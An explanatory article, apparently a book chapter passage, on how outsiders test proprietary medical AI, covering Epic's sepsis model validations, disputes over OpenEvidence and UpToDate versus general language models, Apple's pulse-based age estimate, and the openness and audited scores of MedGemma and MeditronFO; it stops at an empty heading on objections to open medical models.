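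Saved answers are hard to find later if nobody published them. In October 2026, a user on the OpenAI forum asked for old outputs, logs and test data from the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, two years after OpenAI had shut it down. By mid-November, nobody had replied.

Saved answers cover only the questions the original team asked, so they cannot show how the model would have handled another hospital's patients or a reworded question. Before a model is retired, a hospital can run its own cases on both the old model and the replacement, as OpenAI advises its customers to do. If both get the same cases right, the hospital has some reason to keep relying on its earlier test. If they differ, the hospital learns this while it can still examine the old model's answers.

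## What did outsiders find when they tested proprietary clinical models?

A hospital that has installed a proprietary product can test it on patients it has already treated, as long as it kept the product's scores. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked a sepsis alarm this way. The alarm is sold by Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of patient-record software. A team at NYU Langone Health had less access when it compared two AI tools for doctors, because it could only type in questions like any other user. Researchers at Duke and Emory who doubted an Apple result had no access, so they trained their own models on other people's data.

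### Epic's sepsis alarm at Michigan

Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, is hard to recognise early, and more patients die when treatment is delayed. Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the model uses each patient's record to calculate a risk score between 0 and 100. It is a regression formula, far simpler than a foundation model. Epic does not publish the formula, but told MedCity News (2021) that administrators at its customers can see it and all its inputs.

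Epic's information sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. In June 2021 a Michigan team including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh reported an AUC of 0.63 in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The team used scores that Epic's software had already stored for 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. It defined sepsis much as Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention do. According to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the team also left out scores from after a clinician had stepped in.

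Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At a threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The 843 cases it caught made up 12% of the stays with alerts, so clinicians would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that if clinicians had re-examined patients at every alert, they would have had to examine 109 to find one whose sepsis would begin within four hours.

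Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more than the two thirds of sepsis cases missed at the tested threshold of 6. Raising the threshold would not change the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

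Epic also said the model would probably have caught 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The Michigan team had already reported these patients, who had sepsis and were flagged by the model but did not get antibiotics in time. Jercich describes them as 7% of the patients whom clinicians missed, but 183 is 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases. Finding them would have meant responding to alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, or about 38 stays for each patient. Some hospitals might accept that for a disease this deadly.

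Other studies favoured Epic's model. Researchers at the University of Colorado's health system found it more accurate than their existing warning score, and a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina linked it to lower sepsis mortality. In September 2021 Epic (2021) publicised an independent study that found faster antibiotics and better outcomes. MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland, ran the randomised study, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Its result is compatible with an AUC of 0.63, because it measured the effect of the alerts together with the doctors and pharmacists who responded to them, and even mediocre alerts can help if they bring someone to the bedside sooner.

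### Why Epic and Michigan got different numbers

Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotics as an input.

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record, and the patient's score rises at 12:15. A test that uses scores from the whole stay counts this patient as correctly ranked, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

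The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which researchers calculated the model's AUC three times for 77,000 hospitalised adults. It was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture, the test for bacteria in the blood. Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 falls between the first two figures, so timing could explain much of the disagreement. Clinicians need the warning early, and the earliest scores did little better than chance.

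Other outside tests of the same model gave very different results, ranging from 0.47 to 0.83 according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Part of the spread comes from differences between hospitals. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, covers another study, in which the model missed more true cases than two simple bedside scores and gave its warnings later.

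### Two outside tests that supported Epic's new figures

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had started work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan article came out, so the article may have influenced the revision but cannot have prompted it. Version 2 uses a more flexible method based on decision trees. Epic trained it to predict Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. Each hospital can retrain the model on its own patients' data.

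Andrew Wong, lead author of the critical 2021 study, also led the largest test of version 2. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four American health systems. Singh was again among the researchers. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's staff had told the researchers in an online meeting that the company's own figures were 0.83 to 0.86.

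Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham in the Boston area and got 0.89, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 in Epic's customer documentation. The hospitals stored the scores without showing them to clinicians, so alerts could not affect who received antibiotics and therefore who counted as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues could not rule out this effect because all four of their health systems were already using version 2 for patient care.

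| Test | Encounters or patients | Version 1 (AUC) | Version 2 (AUC) | Epic's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 38,455 hospital stays | 0.63 | | 0.76–0.83 |
| Michigan, 2024, before sepsis criteria were met | 77,000 patients | 0.62 | | 0.76–0.83 |
| Four health systems, 2026 | 227,091 visits and stays | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.83–0.86 (version 2) |
| Mass General Brigham, 2026 | 198,494 visits and stays | | 0.89 | 0.84–0.88 (version 2) |

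The four-system row gives the fairest measure of the improvement, because both versions scored the same patients. Version 2 was better at every site. Comparing the AUC of 0.63 in 2021 with 0.92 in 2026 would exaggerate the improvement, because the 2021 study covered only people admitted to hospital, while the later ones included emergency patients who went home the same day and were easy to rank as low risk. These same-day patients made up 68% of the encounters at Mass General Brigham. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, version 2's AUC was 0.75.

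The AUC also depended on the definition of sepsis. For the same patients in Boston, it was 0.85 with the definition used for national surveillance and 0.94 with the one used for hospital quality reports.

Version 2 also depends less on clinicians' suspicions than version 1 did. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis), the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues similarly conclude that the model did not get significantly worse when they used only early scores, but in their own results for Sepsis-3, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order.

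The alerts were unreliable despite a good AUC. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged at the four health systems had sepsis. To catch one case in the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the share caught there from 60% to about 42%.

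The two tests support Epic's figures for version 2 after local training, but they do not validate one fixed model, because each hospital's model has different weights. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so copying Emory's setting at another hospital could produce very different alerts. Wong and colleagues could not assess how the model performs without retraining, because all four sites had retrained it. Neither study measured whether fewer patients died.

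### OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI against general models

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI answer doctors' clinical questions using the medical literature. Neither tool's developer has made its base model or training methods public. OpenEvidence has advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such tools beat the general models that anyone can use.

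The group, led by the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann at NYU Langone, posted that preprint in December 2025 and published an extended version in *Nature Medicine* on June 12, 2026. In the preprint, the researchers sent 1,000 test items to the general models through their APIs and entered the same items into the two clinical tools by hand in a web browser. Half the items came from MedQA, a set of licensing-style exam questions on which Google had tested Med-PaLM 2. The other half came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, where another AI model, GPT-4.1, graded each answer against criteria that physicians wrote. Entering items by hand kept the sample small. Neither clinical tool has dated snapshots, so the researchers could record only the month in which they used each one.

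For the journal version, the team replaced the general models with newer ones, had a panel of three AI models grade answers, and added a test with human graders. The journal version's scores are from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

| System (preprint / journal version) | MedQA, preprint | MedQA, journal | HealthBench, preprint | HealthBench, journal |
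|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 / GPT-5.2 | 96.2% | 94.2% | 97.0 | 88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.6% | 97.4% | 90.5 | 79.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 / Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.4% | 90.2% | 87.7 | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 89.6% | 74.3 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 88.4% | 75.2 | 61.3 |

The clinical tools' MedQA scores are identical in the preprint and the journal article, which suggests that the team reused the tools' answers from autumn 2025 and updated only the general models. If so, the journal article compares newer general models with older versions of the clinical tools. The age difference would not explain the overall result, because the general models were already ahead in the preprint, where all the answers were about equally old.

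The exam result is the weaker part of the evidence. Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500 (0.6 percentage points) in the journal version, and the difference in the preprint was not statistically significant. The gaps on HealthBench are much larger. But every system's HealthBench score is 9 to 14 points lower in the journal version than in the preprint, probably because of the new graders, so the scores depend heavily on the graders.

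The human test avoids this problem. The team took 100 questions that physicians had put to language models and collected answers from the five systems and from Google's AI Overview, the summary at the top of its search results. Twelve clinicians, who did not know which system had written each answer, rated them for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. Each answer received three ratings, for a total of 1,800. The three general models came out ahead on average and on most questions, and the two clinical tools did about as well as the AI Overview.

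### The companies' objections and a rival study

Both companies rejected the study, and Spichak (2026) describes their objections in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. OpenEvidence wrote to the journal's editors demanding a retraction. Its co-founder Daniel Nadler cited data contamination in the general models, a concern the article's peer reviewers had also raised. The objection is fair for MedQA and HealthBench, but OpenEvidence's base model may also have been trained on those benchmarks, and nobody outside the company can check. The 100 physician questions, which came out of that peer review, are much less exposed to contamination.

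UpToDate objected that the sample was small and not reproducible and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. Both points have some merit. The researchers published their rating guide and sample questions but not the full set of 100, so another group cannot repeat the test. The physicians rated answers by judgement rather than against agreed correct answers. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that such a rating would favour general models because they are more fluent. She and Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre, still considered the physicians' comparison the most compelling part of the study.

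OpenEvidence also alleged a hidden conflict of interest, saying the NYU team had asked for API access to power a competing in-house tool and published the article after the company refused. Oermann stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its relevant interests. The preprint's disclosures include his consulting for Google, whose Gemini model had the highest MedQA score in the journal version.

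A later preprint reached the opposite conclusion. In it, 149 physicians compared answers to 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence and 187 from HealthBench. They preferred OpenEvidence's answers to those of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on all five measures, by 25 to 39 percentage points on the doctors' questions. Spichak reports that none of the authors works for OpenEvidence, but the company helped to develop and run the data collection and paid the physicians.

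The two results may be less contradictory than they look. The later study also rated the quality of each answer's sources and how easily a doctor could verify it, which suits a tool that cites the literature. Its questions came from people who had chosen to use OpenEvidence, perhaps for the things it does well, and OpenEvidence may have improved since the NYU team tested it. The later study is more precise because it used 620 questions rather than 100 and far more physicians, but the NYU study is less open to the company's influence. The 620 questions are public, so a group with no ties to either side could test the same products on them.

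Neither study can show why one system did better, because the clinical tools' base models and search methods are secret. The studies also cannot show whether patients do better when their doctors use one tool rather than another. Ghassemi told Spichak there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Rodman regards the two clinical tools as reference materials and doubts that anyone expects those to affect outcomes.

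### Apple's estimate of age from the pulse

The Apple Watch shines light into the skin and measures how the reflected light changes with each heartbeat, a technique called photoplethysmography (PPG). Apple's researchers trained a foundation model on PPG recordings from about 141,000 volunteers, some covering up to three years. They reported that it could estimate age with an average error of 3.2 years. Later Apple papers reported errors of 2.89 years from the pulse alone, 2.46 years with behavioural data added, and about 2.4 years for healthy people. Other groups' estimates had typically been off by seven to ten years. Apple has released neither the models nor the volunteers' data.

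In *Data-hugging shields proprietary AI models from research that could disprove them*, Karpurapu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to get a similar result from UK Biobank, a large British health database that researchers can apply to use. The Duke and Emory researchers trained two neural networks of their own to predict age from the database's pulse recordings of 170,624 people. For comparison, they also predicted age from the arterial stiffness index, a standard measure calculated from the shape of the pulse. As a baseline, they guessed the average age for everyone. The last column below is 1 − (the method's mean squared error ÷ the mean squared error from guessing the average).

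| Method | Average error (years) | Share of the variation in age explained |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the average age | 6.98 | 0% |
| Arterial stiffness index | 6.78 | 4% |
| SMoLK, a small network | 5.97 | 22% |
| ResNet, a larger network | 5.24 | 36% |

Karpurapu and colleagues describe this as only marginally better than guessing the average. That understates their result, since the larger network cut the error by a quarter, but 5.24 is still far from 3.2.

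Their study is a replication attempt with different data and a different model, so it cannot show that Apple's figure is wrong for Apple's volunteers. The differences do not all point the same way:

- UK Biobank measured the pulse at the finger, which usually gives a cleaner signal than the wrist. This should have helped the Duke and Emory researchers.
- Their participants were roughly 40 to 70 years old, while Apple included adults of any age. If ages are spread evenly over a range, guessing the middle gives an average error of a quarter of its width, or 7.5 years for ages 40 to 70 and 15.5 for 18 to 80. The narrower range therefore makes a small error easier to reach.
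- Each UK Biobank recording is one short pulse shape of 100 points, taken at rest. Apple had long recordings from daily life, which also capture how the time between heartbeats varies, something that changes with age. This is the most plausible innocent explanation for Apple's better result.
- Apple's model was different and first learned from a large amount of unlabelled data. Karpurapu and colleagues accept that another model or more tuning could have done better on UK Biobank, though they doubt it would close the gap.

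Their strongest argument is that arterial stiffness varies greatly among people of the same age, even though it rises with age. In UK Biobank, a quarter of 40-year-olds had a stiffness index above 8.8 metres per second, higher than the median of 8.4 at age 50. If the shape of the pulse mostly reflects stiffness, it cannot reveal age to within three years. Apple has not explained which features its model uses, so nobody can tell whether it found a better signal or an artefact of its data. The article includes no response from Apple.

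Karpurapu and colleagues also suggest that doubts about the age estimate should extend to the watch's detection of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. This inference is much weaker, and they themselves call the two "totally different problems". Their experiment could not test it because atrial fibrillation shows up as irregular timing between beats, which a single pulse does not contain. They cite more direct evidence from an earlier independent evaluation, in which the Apple Watch could not classify 27.9% of electrical heart recordings, but those recordings came from a different sensor than the one used to estimate age. To test the age claim itself, outsiders would need Apple's model, Apple's data or another large set of wrist recordings. The researchers propose public datasets and a neutral testing platform to make such tests possible.

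### How much do results drop in outside tests?

Epic's tools are the only proprietary products here with enough outside tests to pool. Researchers at Northwell Health did so in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), which covers 22 studies, 2.3 million patients and 34 sites. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* gives these pooled AUCs:

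| Epic model | What it predicts | Pooled AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | Unplanned intensive care or death on the ward | 0.79 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | Risk of dying | 0.76 |
| Unplanned Readmission Model | Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.70 |
| Sepsis Model | Sepsis | 0.65 |
| Risk of Patient No-Show | Missed appointments | 0.62 |

All five averages were lower than Epic's own figures. For the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models, they were also below the confidence intervals Epic had reported, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies covered first-generation models and pointed to Wong and colleagues' test of version 2. The reply is accurate, but in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old sepsis model, compared with 95 using version 2.

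Drops of this size are common for models of every kind. The sepsis model's pooled AUC is 0.11 to 0.18 below Epic's figures, and the median AUC of the 104 cardiovascular models in Van Calster and colleagues' review fell by 0.12 on outside patients. Researchers could run the cardiovascular models from published formulas, so secrecy does not by itself cause a drop. It mostly delays the discovery of one. Epic's sepsis model had been on sale for about three years when the Michigan study appeared.

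Some models do well outside the hospitals that built them. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke's health system, on 205,005 encounters at the emergency departments of another system, Summa Health, and measured AUCs of 0.906 to 0.960. Some of the researchers were from Duke, so this was an external validation but not an independent one. Epic's version 2 also did well in two tests, but it had been trained locally at every site, and both models performed best on emergency patients, who are easier to rank by risk than the very sick.

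## Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

The Duke and Emory researchers who doubted Apple's age estimate couldn't run Apple's model, so they trained their own. Their model did worse, and Apple's figure is still unchecked. Researchers who work on medical text or X-rays have better substitutes, because several companies and universities now publish medical models that anyone can download. How much researchers can prove with a substitute depends on how they use it.

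### Building new work and rebuilding old results

If a hospital team uses an open-weight model to build a tool that summarises patient notes, and publishes its instructions, fine-tuned weights and test cases, another group can rerun the test years later and either get the same score or work out why not. They can check the original result directly because the team used an open model from the start.

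Rebuilding a closed system on an open model can test whether the method works with a different model, but it cannot verify the original results. If another group attached ELIXR's X-ray adapter to an open language model and the system answered 57% of the test questions correctly, that would show that the method works without PaLM 2. It would not verify Google's published 58.7%, because a scoring error in Google's test would not affect the new system's results.

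Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* compares MedSigLIP, a newer open-weight image encoder trained on several kinds of medical image, with the encoder from ELIXR. The task was to recognise 13 findings on CheXpert X-rays without labelled examples. MedSigLIP's mean AUC was 0.844, against 0.824 for the ELIXR encoder, although the ELIXR encoder was better at pleural effusion (0.930 against 0.914). This result makes it more believable that models can learn to read X-rays from images paired with text. But Google copied the ELIXR figures from earlier work, so the comparison is not evidence that 0.824 was right.

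### How Google made MedGemma

MedGemma is a family of open-weight medical models that Google built on Gemma 3, its general-purpose open-weight model, and released in 2025. The smaller model has 4 billion weights and reads images and text. The main version of the larger model has 27 billion weights and reads only text.

To make the 4-billion-parameter model, Google's team first continued training Gemma 3's image encoder on 33 million medical images with matching text. All but about 635,000 of these were small patches of tissue slides. The team then retrained the language component to work with the changed encoder. The last stage combined distillation, in which a model learns to copy the answers of a larger "teacher" model, with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The 27-billion-parameter text model went through only this last stage. The teacher model also generated 200,000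 of the practice questions.

*Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) announced an updated 4-billion-parameter model in January. It can also handle CT and MRI scans, whole tissue slides and pairs of X-rays taken at different times. The encoder accepts only two-dimensional images, so the team feeds in each CT or MRI scan as a stack of up to 85 slices. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists new private training data, including 605,732 chest X-rays from an Indian hospital system, 282,963 CT studies and 167,674 MRI studies from American imaging centres, and 335,825 tissue slides.

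Google has not named the teacher model or released the private images or the general data behind Gemma 3. Outsiders therefore can't retrain MedGemma or check whether the teacher was trained on the test questions and passed on the answers. Google's team writes that rising scores on older public tests may partly reflect test questions leaking into training data.

### Have outsiders reproduced MedGemma's scores?

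One group has come close while doing other work. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), at the Swiss university EPFL, needed a strong model to compare with their own in *MeditronFO*, so they downloaded the 27-billion-parameter text version of MedGemma and ran it on four public question sets.

| Question set | Google's score (2025) | EPFL's score (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing-style questions) | 87.7% | 87.4% |
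| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 74.2% | 73.7% |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 76.8% | 77.6% |
| MedXpertQA (harder specialist questions) | 25.7% | 25.2% |

All four scores agree to within a point. This agreement makes a serious scoring error unlikely, even though Google spent extra computation on each question in at least three of the tests. It does not rule out data contamination, since leaked questions would raise both groups' scores equally. Nobody outside Google could check the 86.5% reported for Med-PaLM 2 in this way.

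### What frozen weights offer, and what the licence takes back

Google Research's *MedGemma* announcement argues that downloadable models suit medicine because their weights are frozen and, unlike a model behind an API, "will not change unexpectedly over time". The *MedGemma Technical Report* recommends MedGemma over Gemini, Google's closed model, to developers who need a fixed version for their documentation, or who want to run the model offline or have full control over adapting it. It recommends Gemini to those who mainly want the best performance across many tasks.

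MedGemma's history supports the argument about frozen weights. Version 1.5 beat version 1 on most tests, but its score on SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images, fell from 72.3 to 59.8, and its accuracy on PubMedQA fell from 73.4% to 67.6%. Google's researchers consider SLAKE flawed because it scores answers by matching words. Because the weights are open, a hospital whose tool relied on version 1 could keep using it. If Google had offered MedGemma only through an API and replaced version 1, the tool might have got worse.

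The licence weakens this guarantee a little. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) lets the company end a user's rights if the user breaks the terms, or if Google reasonably concludes that a health regulator may treat it as the manufacturer of a medical device because of what the user is doing. The user must then delete every copy, including fine-tuned versions. Other people could still reproduce the user's published work from their own copies of MedGemma, but they might no longer be able to get the fine-tuned version legally.

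Unlike its terms for MedLM, Google's terms for MedGemma do not ban clinical use outright. Anyone who distributes the model must seek a regulator's authorisation where required and pass the restrictions on to later users. A hospital could therefore test MedGemma in patient care under the usual rules for research and devices. Much would need testing, since Google writes that MedGemma "isn't yet clinical-grade".

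### MedGemma beside larger closed models

The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, published in April 2026, contains the newest broad comparison in medical imaging. Google ran its 4-billion-parameter MedGemma model and two much larger closed models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, on the same tasks. The chest X-ray rows give F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the model flags. The other rows give the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows whether Google had trained MedGemma on data from the same source as the test.

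| Task | MedGemma 1.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | Trained on same source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 69.1 | 94.3 | 95.1 | Yes |
| MedXpertQA, text only | 16.4 | 67.7 | 78.2 | No |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 48.2 | 47.8 | 51.2 | No |
| Chest X-rays, ChestX-ray14 | 48.4 | 44.8 | 46.9 | No |
| Photographs of the retina | 76.8 | 66.9 | 63.4 | Yes |
| Patches of tissue slides | 70.0 | 59.3 | 59.1 | Yes |
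| Photographs of skin | 73.5 | 79.5 | 84.0 | Yes |
| CT scans | 61.1 | 62.9 | 61.0 | Yes |
| MRI scans | 64.7 | 60.3 | 55.5 | Yes |

The closed models score much higher on written questions, while MedGemma, the small open model, matches or beats them on most image tests. Some of its lead comes from having trained on other cases from the collections used in the retina, tissue and scan tests, so it had already learned how those clinics take and label their images. The two chest X-ray tests are fairer, and on those the three models score within four points of one another.

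None of the models does well on the CT and MRI tests. The best result is 64.7%, and guessing would score 50% because the tests contain equal numbers of cases with and without each condition.

Google's team also adjusted the instructions for MedGemma by hand and reports that wording changes sometimes affected scores significantly. Outsiders can download MedGemma and try other wordings on the public X-rays, but not on the skin, tissue, CT and MRI images, which Google has kept private.

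MedGemma, an open medical model, quickly lost its lead over the closed Gemini models on X-rays. In Google's 2025 tests on CheXpert, MedGemma scored 48.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0. By April 2026, MedGemma had gained 0.1 points, while Gemini 3 Pro had reached 51.2. A specialised open model may need regular updates to stay ahead of general closed ones.

### MeditronFO, a fully open medical model

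MedGemma's training data is secret, and so is much of the data behind other open-weight medical models. In May 2026 the EPFL team released MeditronFO, which it describes as the first fully open process for making medical language models. The team fine-tuned five fully open base models, the largest of which, Apertus-70B, has 70 billion weights. As a control, it also fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B, the base of MedGemma, on the same data.

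The training set has 533,888 questions with answers. About 196,000 come from public medical question sets. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote the rest, a mix of new exam questions, short patient cases and questions based on 14,192 clinical guidelines. The same model then answered every question. When a question had a known answer, the model made eight attempts, and the team dropped the question if none matched.

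To reduce contamination, the team searched for training questions that shared eight consecutive words or word fragments with a test question, then deleted those that were also similar overall. This removed 4,197 of 600,361 rows, nearly all from the public question sets.

Physicians took part at two points. Four clinicians rewrote the instructions for generating questions. For example, they narrowed a ban on "outdated" treatments because older treatments may be the right choice where resources are scarce. One clinician then checked 60 items from an early version of the data and rejected ten. The team changed its process in response, but it relied on two language models to screen a sample of the final data. The models flagged 9.7% and 12.2% of the sample, which would be roughly 50,000 to 65,000 rows in the full set. The real number of bad rows could be higher or lower, because on the clinician's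 60 items each model missed three of the six factual errors and flagged some items the clinician had accepted.

The first three columns of scores below are percentages. HealthBench makes up the fifth test in the average, along with the four question sets.

| Model | Openness | MedQA | HealthBench | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | Fully open | 61.9 | 39.4 | 48.4 |
| Apertus-70B after MeditronFO training | Fully open | 71.1 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
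| Gemma 3 27B | Open-weight | 76.9 | 55.4 | 58.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B after MeditronFO training | Open-weight base, public medical data | 78.2 | 56.2 | 58.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | Open-weight | 87.4 | 54.8 | 63.8 |

The best Apertus model is 9.2 points behind MedGemma. The Gemma control, trained on the same medical data as Apertus, finished about four points ahead of it, so that part of the gap probably comes from the base model. The other five points or so separate the Gemma control from MedGemma, which has the same base, so they must come from the medical training. Google's private images can't be the cause, because the text version of MedGemma did not train on images. The unnamed teacher, the reinforcement learning and leaked test questions are all possible causes, but Google's secrecy makes it hard to choose between them.

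MedGemma's advantage is mostly on exams. When three language models compared answers to 516 patient cases, they chose the Gemma control's answer over MedGemma's 57% of the time, counting ties as half. Their majority choice had matched that of clinicians on 75% of earlier pairs of answers, so this evidence is useful, but weaker than a vote by physicians.

About half of Apertus-70B's gain on HealthBench from MeditronFO training disappears after adjusting for its longer answers. The training also lowered its score on a test of following instructions from 63.4 to 42.9, which would worry a hospital that relies on written instructions to keep a model within limits.

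### What can an auditor do with MeditronFO?

If MedGemma or MeditronFO recommends an unsafe dose of an antibiotic for children, an auditor can run more cases to see how often this happens. With MeditronFO, the auditor can also search the medical training data for the drug, correct any mistakes in the examples that mention it, and retrain the model. Training Apertus-70B on the full set took 64 processors about three hours, which a university computing centre could manage.

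| Auditor's task | MedGemma | MeditronFO on Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Run the exact model on new cases | Yes | Yes |
| Search the medical training data for test questions | No | Yes |
| Search the base model's training data | No | Yes, but it is enormous |
| Remove some medical data and retrain | No | Yes |
| Check what the teacher model learned from | No | No |

When the EPFL team removed the public question sets from the data, Apertus-70B's exam average fell by 3.4 points. Removing any one of the three synthetic sets lowered it by about a point or less. Most of the measurable benefit therefore came from questions much like those in the tests, so the higher scores may not reflect better medical ability.

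Auditors also need access to the training data to check for contamination. The EPFL check removed 1,000 PubMedQA rows that resembled test questions. Google's list of MedGemma's training data also includes 1,000 PubMedQA examples. Google says it used only the training portions of its question sets, and the matching numbers may be a coincidence. Google has not released the file, which would let an auditor settle the matter in minutes.

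Even MeditronFO is not fully open. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what data gpt-oss-120b was trained on, so errors or test questions in that data could have reached MeditronFO through gpt-oss-120b's answers. The team also couldn't republish the guidelines because of their licences, so it released the list of sources and the program that collects them instead. Because websites change, running the program again might not collect the same text.

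### Llama 3.1 against GPT-4 on hard diagnoses

MedGemma and MeditronFO are fairly small. In March 2025, researchers at Harvard Medical School published a test of a much larger open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave Llama 70 cases that an earlier study had given to GPT-4, and physicians assessed the answers.

Gaige's *Open-Source AI Matches Top Proprietary LLM in Solving Tough Medical Cases* reports that Llama included the correct diagnosis in 70% of cases and GPT-4 in 64%. Llama listed it first in 41% of cases and GPT-4 in 37%. With 70 cases, the six-point difference in including the correct diagnosis is about four patients, so the result supports calling the models equal but not calling Llama better.

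Llama might have seen the older cases during training. To check, the researchers added 22 cases that the journal published after Llama's training ended, for a total of 92. Llama named the correct diagnosis in 73% of the new cases and put it first in 45%. If it had mainly been remembering the older cases, its score on the new ones should have dropped. But with only 22 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 73% runs from about 52% to 87%, so a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed. Gaige gives no GPT-4 score for the new cases, so they can't be used to compare the two models.

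Since OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 in October 2026, outsiders can rerun only Llama's half of the study.

### How large is the gap now?

On written exams, the gap between open and closed models depends heavily on a model's size and on how much its makers disclose. The MedQA scores below come from several teams using somewhat different procedures, so differences of a point or two mean little.

| Model | Kind | MedQA |
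|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion weights | Open-weight | 90.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | Open-weight, medical | 87.4% |
| MedGemma 2, small version | Open-weight, medical | 82.3% |
| OLMo-2-32B after MeditronFO training | Fully open, medical | 72.3% |

MedGemma 2 is the newest of these. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced it on December 3 and called it Google's most advanced open model for healthcare. Its small version scores 13 points higher than MedGemma 1.5, which scored 69.1%, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026). That version is small enough for a phone and does better on MedQA than Gemma 3 27B did.

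MedQA makes the gap look smaller than it is because the best models already score near the maximum. On the harder MedXpertQA, Gemini 3 Pro answered 78.2% of text questions correctly, MedGemma 27B about 25% and the best MeditronFO model 18.4%. Medical models of this size cannot yet replace the best closed models for difficult reasoning.

Large open-weight models compare better. Tarabanis and colleagues tested 14 models on 449 cardiology questions. DeepSeek R1 scored highest, at 86.9%, ahead of OpenEvidence, the closed clinical search tool (81.3%), and GPT-4o (80.9%). Searching a library of guidelines and textbooks raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 76.6% to 86.0% and DeepSeek R1's from 86.9% to 88.1%, so the choice between those two models mattered little once they had good sources. The study left out questions with images. Companies have since replaced the closed models it tested, so its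 results apply only to that generation.

### Objections to open medical models

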